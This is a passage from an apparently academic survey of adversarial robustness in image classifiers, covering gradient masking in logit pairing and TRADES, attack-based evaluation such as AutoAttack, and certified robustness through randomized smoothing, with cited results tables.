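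None of the methods in the benchmark comes close to the 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack that Bunzel lists for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. Pan and Yao note that the leading models on public leaderboards use much larger networks and varied training recipes, and increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of computer-generated training images. They warn that some of these images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores. A ResNet-18 trained with any of the best objectives on only the original 50,000 images, minus a small number held back for validation, still misclassifies about half of the test images under attack, including those it gets wrong without one.

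## When does a stability penalty only make a network look robust?

A penalty on adversarial copies acts only on the copies that the training attack finds. Training can lower the penalty by making the network's output stable throughout the perturbation budget, or by distorting the loss surface so that the attack no longer finds the harmful copies. Accuracy under that attack rises either way. In the second case, called gradient masking, gradient attacks fail although adversarial inputs still exist. Adversarial logit pairing is the best-documented case of gradient masking with a stability penalty.

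### Pairing clean and attacked images

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to defend ImageNet classifiers. For a clean image x with label y and an attacked copy x′, they minimised

L(x, y) + L(x′, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x′) )

where z(x) is the network's list of logits and D is a squared-difference loss. Adversarial training gives both pictures the label "cat", they argued, but contains no signal that the attacked picture resembles one particular cat. The pairing term supplies that signal. TRADES has a similar penalty but compares probabilities, and it has no label loss on the copy. Adding 5 to every logit of the copy would leave the TRADES penalty unchanged and raise the pairing penalty.

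Kannan and colleagues tested logit pairing with targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen wrong class. The budget was 16/255, and no attack took more than ten steps. An ordinary network kept 0.7% accuracy, and one trained with logit pairing kept 27.9%. The paper's abstract compares the 27.9% with 1.5%, the result of an earlier form of adversarial training on ImageNet. Their own adversarial training with PGD, on a mixture of clean and attacked images, reached 3.9%.

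Ten steps of at most 2/255 can move a pixel value by up to 20/255, but the allowed range is 32/255 wide. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used the released ImageNet model and evaluation code, and found that raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 greatly reduced accuracy. When they ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.6% of the images. When any wrong label counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%.

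Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result in private correspondence, but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. Another reason for doubt is that the released model was trained with a label loss on clean images only, whereas the paper mainly recommended applying that loss to attacked images too.

Xie and Yuille (2019) largely settled the matter in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* by training new models with the recommended loss. The table gives their results at the same budget, along with those of a network from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) that was trained only on attacked images.

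| Training method on ImageNet | Attack steps in training | Accuracy, 10-step PGD | Accuracy, 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, original settings | 10 | 38.1% | 2.1% |
| Logit pairing, Xie and Yuille's settings | 10 | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| Logit pairing, Xie and Yuille's settings | 30 | 48.8% | 23.0% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images only | 30 | 52.5% | 39.2% |

With the original settings, the recommended method looked robust against a ten-step attack but collapsed against a 2,000-step one, much like the released model. Training against a stronger attack gave it some real robustness, but plain adversarial training did even better. The low baseline of 3.9% had therefore made the pairing term look far more useful than it was.

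### How a short attack stalls

Suppose an attacker moves from the clean image towards the edge of the budget, and let t run from 0 to 1 along the way. On a rippled surface the attacker's loss might be

g(t) = t + 0.05 · sin(40t)

The loss rises overall, from 0 at the clean image to 1.04 at the edge, but its slope, 1 + 2cos(40t), is negative in part of every ripple. An attack that starts at t = 0 and climbs in small steps stops at the top of the first ripple, at t = 0.05, where the loss is only 0.10. If training uses the copy from that point, the penalty will be small even though the network is unstable further out. An attack that starts at t = 0.9 climbs to 1.04, and one with steps longer than a ripple may also get past the first peak.

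Engstrom and colleagues found signs of this in the real network. They plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss near the image and made the loss surface bumpier. Attacks needed more steps than on an ordinary network but still succeeded.

They also pointed out two ways logit pairing departs from the robust-optimisation objective of Mądry and colleagues. That objective minimises the label loss only on the worst copies, while logit pairing also minimises it on clean images. Kannan and colleagues also trained against targeted attacks, which lower the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the true class, and so may not find the most harmful copy in the budget.

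Later experiments give each point some support. Xie and Yuille found that removing clean images from ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy against a 2,000-step attack from 20.9% to 39.2%. They traced the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using averages over the batch, because clean and attacked images have different averages. Training on both kinds of image with separate normalisation layers for each gave 38.3%, so clean images do little harm in themselves. Adding logit pairing to this setup lowered accuracy to 35.3%.

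The evidence on training with targeted attacks is mixed. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks on Tiny ImageNet. When they used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, networks trained with untargeted attacks had 17.9% accuracy under the strongest test, compared with 9.4% for those trained with targeted attacks. When they used only attacked images, untargeted training gave 12.5% and targeted training gave 16.3%. Untargeted training also reduced accuracy on clean images to 19.6% in that case.

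### Which forms of logit pairing failed

Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that take much less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both add Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues were surprised that clean logit pairing worked, and it is hard to see why making the logits for a cat image resemble those for a lorry image should protect either image.

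Mosbach and colleagues retrained networks with these methods and varied the attack's step size, number of steps and number of random restarts. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from one starting point. Their strongest attack took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 starting points, or two million gradient steps per image. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, they increased the attack from ten steps from one starting point to 400 larger steps from each of 100 starting points.

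| Dataset and training method | Accuracy, default PGD | Accuracy, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |
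| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial pairing model | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training with pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The methods that need little computation gave almost no real protection. Adversarial logit pairing kept most of its robustness on MNIST and some on CIFAR-10, even in the version shown here, whose label loss used only clean images. That version failed on Tiny ImageNet, where adding the pairing term to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even the small gains were real, since a distorted loss surface might still have kept their strongest attack from finding some adversarial examples.

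Clean logit pairing on MNIST still scored 29.1% against an attack that took 200 large steps from a single start, but only 4.1% when the attack used 10,000 starts. Label smoothing, a related technique, trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the right class. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found the same kind of failure there, concluding that label smoothing gives no real robustness and leads gradient attacks to poor local optima.

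### When TRADES overstates robustness

TRADES also rewards a network for making the attack used in training fail, so its results deserve the same suspicion. However, the published CIFAR-10 model, trained with a penalty weight β of 6, keeps most of its measured robustness under AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports 53.08% accuracy under that attack, compared with 56.43% under 1,000 steps of PGD.

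Smaller penalty weights are riskier. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed. One network scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another scored 28.7% under PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack. A researcher choosing between them by PGD accuracy would have picked the less robust one.

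To measure how often this happens, they compared PGD with Square Attack, a gradient-free part of AutoAttack that makes random changes to the input and keeps those that help the attack. They called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100, at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
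|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also helped. At 0.01, with β = 3 and a batch size of 128, no run was unstable. These experiments kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues reduced it during training, as most researchers do, all three runs with β = 3 were stable, but all three with β = 1 still failed, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at higher β. Still, the small-β results in Zhang and colleagues' sweep were measured with PGD, so they could be somewhat too high.

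Li and colleagues detected the problem during training with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an attacked copy x′ of x, with g for the gradient of the label loss at x′, it is

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. FOSC estimates how much more loss the attack could gain within the budget if the slopes at x′ held everywhere. Take one pixel value with slope 2 and a budget of 0.03. If the attack has already raised the value by 0.03, the pixel contributes 0.06 − 0.06 = 0. If the attack has lowered it by 0.03, the contribution is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. A high total means that the attack stopped before it had converged, as it tends to do on a rugged surface.

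In unstable runs, FOSC jumped while PGD accuracy barely moved. At about the same time, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, a sign that it had adapted to the specific images the attack produced. Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold, and they did not select any model with a high FOSC. For the seeds that had failed, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs, and clean accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.9%.

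### Testing a claim of stability

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist for evaluating claims of robustness. Kurakin and Goodfellow co-wrote it with Athalye, who had helped to break their defence, logit pairing. One item on the checklist is to release the exact model that was evaluated, which would have avoided the dispute over that defence.

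The simplest check is to double the number of attack steps. If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged and the earlier figure was too high. Researchers should also try several step sizes and random starting points. A larger perturbation budget must make the attack more successful, and a large enough one should reduce accuracy to chance. Attacks with many steps should succeed more often than single-step FGSM. These checks need little beyond the original attack code, and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) still uses the last two to look for masking in a new defence.

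More steps do not help if the gradient is zero. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes none of its labels, but it turns a margin of 2 into a margin of 200. The probability of a wrong class is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD cannot move. Croce and Hein avoid this with a loss that divides one gap between logits by another:

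DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a picture of a fox with logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 for fox, dog and cat, the loss is −1.26/1.95 = −0.65. Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the loss. One published CIFAR-10 defence had 79.7% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 41.2% when it used a targeted form of DLR. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports vanishing gradients in networks trained on voting data and overcomes them with a modified DLR loss.

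Changing the loss can also expose a less extreme fault. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020) noticed that attacks using a margin loss combine two gradients, one for the true class and one for its rival, and the larger can push the attack in a poor direction. They found 6 of 17 defences susceptible. In *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026), a masking method resists ordinary gradient attacks but has almost no accuracy under attacks using the DLR loss. Adding a logit penalty and a consistency term raises that accuracy to nearly the level of TRADES. Logit squeezing also penalises logits, so trusting the gain would require tests with gradient-free attacks and many restarts.

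Gradient-free attacks normally do worse than gradient attacks because they have less information. On the published TRADES model, accuracy was 59.4% under Square Attack and 53.1% under AutoAttack's best gradient attack. So when a gradient-free attack does better than PGD, as in Li and colleagues' unstable runs, that is strong evidence of masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies this test with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on randomly perturbed inputs, and finds masking in one of the types of classifier it tests.

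Passing the test is weaker evidence, because an estimated slope can lead an attack to the same false peak as an exact one. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA once on each MNIST image, and the network trained with logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy, although its true accuracy under attack was at most 5.0%. Transfer attacks offer another check. The attacker makes adversarial copies of the images using a similar, undefended network and tries them on the defended one, so the search doesn't depend on the defended network's loss surface.

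AutoAttack combines several of these remedies. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress slows and resume from the best perturbed input so far. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses DLR. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and the fourth is Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without tuning it for any of them. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

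No fixed set of attacks can adequately test every defence, so Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed around how the specific defence works. For a stability penalty, the attacker considers how training could have lowered the penalty without stabilising the output, then chooses the attack's starting points, step sizes and loss accordingly. Even adaptive attacks may miss weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have broken them all. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still finds no single procedure for detecting gradient masking that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

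## Can stability under noise be turned into a guarantee?

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a lower bound requires a proof. Randomized smoothing makes such a proof possible by adding noise when the classifier is used, as well as during training. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the label with the most votes. Training on noise alone fails because an adversary can choose a direction that noise rarely takes. With smoothing, the adversary must change the majority vote without controlling the noise added after the attack.

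Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call the network that labels the copies the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier g is the result of the vote:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + δ) = c ), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here δ is independent Gaussian noise of strength σ added to every pixel value, as in stability training. The proof requires no assumptions about f, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

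### Why the vote cannot change abruptly

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it. When an attacker changes x to x′, the cloud moves too, but the old and new clouds overlap, and f classifies a noisy copy the same way whichever cloud it came from. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the attacker moves the image by 0.3 in L2 distance. The two clouds share 76% of their probability, so no class can gain or lose more than 24 percentage points of the vote. If "fox" has 90% of the vote at x, it has at least 66% at x′ and still wins.

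The overlap depends only on the distance divided by σ. The number of pixels makes no difference, because the clouds differ only along the line between their centres.

This estimate is too pessimistic. "Fox" could lose the full 24 points only if the decision boundary of f ran midway between the two centres, and then "fox" would have 62% of the votes at x, not 90%. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst f that gives "fox" exactly 90%. This f has to label 90% of the old cloud "fox" and as little as possible of the new one, so it assigns "fox" where the old cloud is densest relative to the new. The ratio of the two densities depends only on the position along the line between the centres, so the worst f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's move.

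Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of this function. The boundary of the worst f lies σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.64 from x. After a move of length r towards it, the share of votes for "fox" is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) − r/σ )

This share is 75% at r = 0.3 and falls to 50% at r = 0.64. Any other f that gives "fox" a 90% share at x gives it at least as large a share at x′.

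With more than two classes, let p_A be the probability of the winning class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

This is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it is 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the other votes are spread over several classes, so that p_B is only 0.05, the radius rises to 0.73. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these two probabilities alone.

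With two classes, this is the formula that Ford and colleagues applied to the network itself, where it relied on the assumption that the decision boundary was nearly flat. For the vote, it gives a guaranteed minimum distance however irregular the boundary of f is.

### Estimating the vote from samples

No one can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
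2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is too high with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it as p_A, set p_B to 1 − p_A and return the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would inflate the estimate. The table shows the effect of the number of copies when σ = 0.5.

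| Copies in step 2 | Bound on p_A if 90% agree | Radius | Bound on p_A if all agree | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

When 90% of the copies agree, 10,000 copies are enough to certify a radius close to the ideal 0.64, but large radii are harder to certify. Even if f gave every possible copy the same label, 100,000 copies could not certify a radius above about 3.8σ. Raising that limit would require far more copies or stronger noise.

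Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. An attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on the 0-to-255 scale.

### Stability training with noise at test time

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, had already combined smoothing with stability training. They trained f on copies with Gaussian noise, using the loss of Zheng and colleagues, and added Gaussian noise again at test time. Their proof measures the difference between the two clouds with the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence. It gives a smaller radius than the later formula, about 0.52 instead of 0.64 for σ = 0.5 and probabilities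 of 0.9 and 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used smoothing to certify 65.6% of test images at an L2 radius of 36 on the 0–255 scale (0.14 on the 0–1 scale), with 80.5% natural accuracy. The best earlier method trained networks so that their robustness could be proved. At the same radius, a single network trained this way certified 53.0% of images with 61.2% natural accuracy, and a sequence of them certified 58.7% with 68.8% natural accuracy. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, the sequence certified more digits than smoothing did (74.6% against 69.0%) but had lower natural accuracy (81.4% against 98.9%).

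Li and colleagues also attacked their classifier. Random noise can mislead a gradient attack, so they averaged the gradient over many noisy copies at each step. Their method did slightly worse than TRADES against small perturbations and better against large ones. Without the test-time noise, the stability-trained network was vulnerable. They write, "We do not claim stability training alone yields adversarial robustness." The guarantee comes from the vote, and stability training increases the radius by making f's predictions more consistent under noise, which raises p_A.

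### How to train the base classifier

A network that has seen only clean images labels noisy ones badly. At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 27.7 from the original, more than 40 times the certified radius in the fox example. The base classifier therefore needs training on noise, and researchers have tried several losses for this. Cohen and colleagues used data augmentation. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a stability loss, like Li and colleagues. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, compared noisy copies with one another, and Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attacked the smoothed classifier during training. With L for the label loss and H for cross-entropy,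 the losses, each averaged over the noise δ, are:

- Noise augmentation: L(x + δ, y)
- Stability training: L(x, y) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )
- Consistency regularization: L(x + δ, y) + λ · H( p̄(x), p(x + δ) )
- Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier: L(x′ + δ, y), where x′ is the result of an attack on the average prediction

Here p̄(x) is the average of the network's predictions over noisy copies of x. Jeong and Shin estimate it from only two copies. Neither their penalty nor the vote uses the clean image.

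They compared these methods and MACER, which trains on a smooth approximation of the certified radius, using the same 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for σ = 0.5. The average radius counts misclassified images as zero, and the accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images.

| Training method | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
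|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.525 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Stability training | 0.521 | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% |
| MACER | 0.691 | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% |
| Adversarial, standard settings | 0.689 | 64.4% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 21.8% |
| Adversarial, best settings found | 0.717 | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% |
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 22.8% |
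| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% |

Compared with noise augmentation, consistency regularization with λ = 10 lowered clean accuracy by less than a point and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 by 14.4 points. Training with λ = 20 took 8.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 4.6 for noise augmentation, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for adversarial training with its best settings. The gain was smaller on ImageNet. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, consistency regularization certified 41% of images, compared with 37% for noise augmentation and 43% for adversarial training.

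Stability training did no better than noise augmentation in this comparison. According to Jeong and Shin, this is because stability training requires the network to perform well on both clean and noisy images, which is harder than performing well on noisy images alone.

Carmon and colleagues found otherwise when they switched from noise augmentation to stability training, keeping the same type of 110-layer network and their other settings. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose by 13 points, while clean accuracy fell by roughly 3. At the same noise strength and radius, Jeong and Shin measured a rise of only 1.1 points, from 42.2% to 43.3%. Li and colleagues also report that stability training beats Gaussian augmentation, but their evidence is a plot whose baseline they describe only as lacking stability training.

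The two comparisons used different stability losses, weights and learning-rate schedules. Carmon and colleagues used the KL divergence with a weight of 6, while Jeong and Shin used cross-entropy with a weight of 2, which they chose for this noise strength after trying five values. Cross-entropy rewards confidence as well as agreement, which could have affected the results, though Jeong and Shin found on MNIST that it worked better than KL divergence in their penalty. Neither paper isolates the cause. The safest reading is that a stability loss can raise certified accuracy at larger radii, but the gain depends heavily on the training settings.

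### Attacking the vote during training

Ordinary adversarial training of f is a poor preparation for smoothing, as Salman and colleagues found, because it looks for images that fool f itself. They wanted images that change the average prediction over noisy copies, and so they maximised

−log( average over δ of p_y(x′ + δ) )

where p_y is the probability of the true class. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the loss of each copy instead, which places the logarithm inside the average, and the attack was ineffective.

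To see why the order matters, suppose a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on each of ten noisy copies of an image. One change to the image lowers this to 0.0001 on a single copy and leaves the other nine alone, so the true class loses one vote out of ten. Another change lowers it to 0.45 on all ten, with a rival class at 0.55, so the true class loses all ten votes. The average loss is 1.02 after the first change and 0.80 after the second, so maximizing the average loss favors the first change. The average probability is 0.81 after the first change and 0.45 after the second, so minimizing the average probability favors the second.

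Training on noisy copies of the attacked images substantially raised certified accuracy. Each figure in the next table comes from the best CIFAR-10 model for that radius.

| Training method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Adversarial (Salman and colleagues) | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
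| Adversarial, with ImageNet pre-training and unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

Extra images helped at small radii but made no real difference at radii of 1.0 and above. On ImageNet, adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. Salman and colleagues used the attack only to find a better f, and kept the same certification procedure and guarantee. They also gave a shorter proof of the radius, based on how fast the smoothed output can change.

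### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often start from a classifier that was never trained on noise. Denoised smoothing adds noise to the image, removes most of it with a separate denoising network, and passes the result to the classifier. The denoiser and classifier together serve as f, which the theorem permits because it makes no assumptions about f. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that denoisers taken from diffusion models, which generate images from noise, give the best certified accuracy at small radii. Denoised images still differ somewhat from the classifier's training images, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) tries to reduce this mismatch.

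Sun and colleagues address a different weakness, the use of one noise strength for every image. With noise augmentation in Jeong and Shin's experiments, σ = 0.25 gave 76.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but could certify none at a radius of 1.0. Raising σ to 1.0 certified 21.6% at that radius but reduced clean accuracy to 47.2%. The best σ varies from image to image, but if the program simply chose it for each image, an attacker might alter the choice, and the proof would no longer hold.

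They also smooth the choice of σ. A first smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list by majority vote, and its certified radius is how far the image can move before the choice could change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using that σ. The guarantee extends to the smaller of the two radii, and each step gets half of the permitted failure probability. To train the first classifier, they certify each training image at every σ on the list, using only 100 noisy copies, and record which σ gives the largest radius.

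On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0, compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6% at a radius of 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. Using the classifier takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

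Other work improves the estimate of the vote. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A makes the certified radius smaller than necessary when the remaining votes are spread over many classes, but bounding every class separately makes each bound looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a compromise that typically behaves as if there were only three to five classes, and gives less conservative certificates without extra computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the need for sampling by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network around the image. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and almost ten times faster certification.

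The original procedure is still used. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains a ResNet-18 with noise augmentation at σ = 0.25 and certifies it using 10,000 noisy copies of each image and a failure probability of 0.001.

### What a certificate costs and covers

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) cites this figure as a reason to train a second model to estimate the radius.

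A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. Such a change can bring the vote close to a tie, and the program will then often abstain even though the true majority has not changed.

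The guarantee also depends on the norm. Gaussian noise protects against changes of limited L2 size, and Li and colleagues show that Laplace noise does the same for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε on d pixel values can move the image by up to ε√d in L2 distance, so the certified L2 radius must be at least that large. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.435. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at that radius, with 86.2% natural accuracy. Carmon and colleagues certified 63.8% with stability training and 500,000 unlabelled images.

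The usual budget of 8/255 requires a certified radius of 1.74. The best of Salman and colleagues' models certify about 25% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75, while the most robust model in *VanillaBench* keeps about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The 75% is only an upper bound on that model's robust accuracy, but the gap suggests how much accuracy models currently lose when their robustness must be proven.

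For ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers an L-infinity budget of only a third of one brightness step, and a budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 12.2. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, so σ and the radius can grow with the resolution. So far the radius has not grown enough, since the best ImageNet models of Salman and colleagues certify 17% of images at a radius of 3.5.

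*Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. One reason is that an attacker's changes need not be small in the norm the theorem uses. A small rotation can move an image much further in L2 distance than any radius in these tables. The proof also shows only that the vote stays the same, so a wrong answer can receive as large a radius as a right one.

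## Is a smoother network always harder to fool?

In randomized smoothing, the certified radius depends on how far the winning class leads the vote. The scores of a single network can provide a similar guarantee without any noise. Suppose that the margin at an image is m, and that the gap between the top score and any other score changes by at most L per unit of distance. An attacker who wants a different label has to close the gap, so the label holds within

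radius = m / L

The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output change to input change. A global constant holds over the whole input space, and a local one holds near a particular image. A smooth network has a small L, but the guaranteed radius also depends on the margin m. If training shrinks m by a larger factor than L, the network becomes smoother but its guarantee gets weaker.

### Dividing every score by 100

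With a margin of 2 and a slope of 10, the radius is 0.2. Dividing all the network's scores by 100 reduces the margin to 0.02 and the slope to 0.1, so the radius is still 0.2. The network is now 100 times smoother, but the highest score at every input is still the highest, so the network makes the same decisions and is fooled by the same attacks.

A Lipschitz constant means little without the margins. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss*, a 2018 paper, estimates a constant of 13.70 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 1.32 for a regularized one, but these numbers alone are not enough to determine which network is more robust. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, which rescaling does not change.

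A small change in probability can still change the label. Suppose that a two-class network gives "fox" a probability of 0.51 on the clean image and 0.49 on the perturbed copy. The KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the label changes. If the probability instead falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the divergence is 0.46, more than 500 times as large, but the label stays the same.

### How a stability penalty can reward low confidence

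The earlier network had a margin of 2 and a slope of 10. If the attacker has a budget of 0.3, the worst copy may lie beyond the decision boundary, with a gap of −1 between the right class and its rival. The table compares the losses before and after dividing the scores by 100.

| | Original scores | Scores divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the clean image | 2 | 0.02 |
| Gap on the worst copy | −1 | −0.01 |
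| Label loss on the clean image | 0.127 | 0.683 |
| KL divergence | 0.829 | 0.0001 |
| Total with a penalty weight of 1 | 0.956 | 0.683 |
| Total with a penalty weight of 6 | 5.10 | 0.684 |

The attack succeeds in both columns, but the hesitant network has the lower total loss at any penalty weight above about 0.67. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network less confident, without moving the decision boundary.

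The label loss resists this. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write the cross-entropy for the true class y as

L = log( 1 + Σₖ≠ᵧ exp( fₖ(x) − fᵧ(x) ) )

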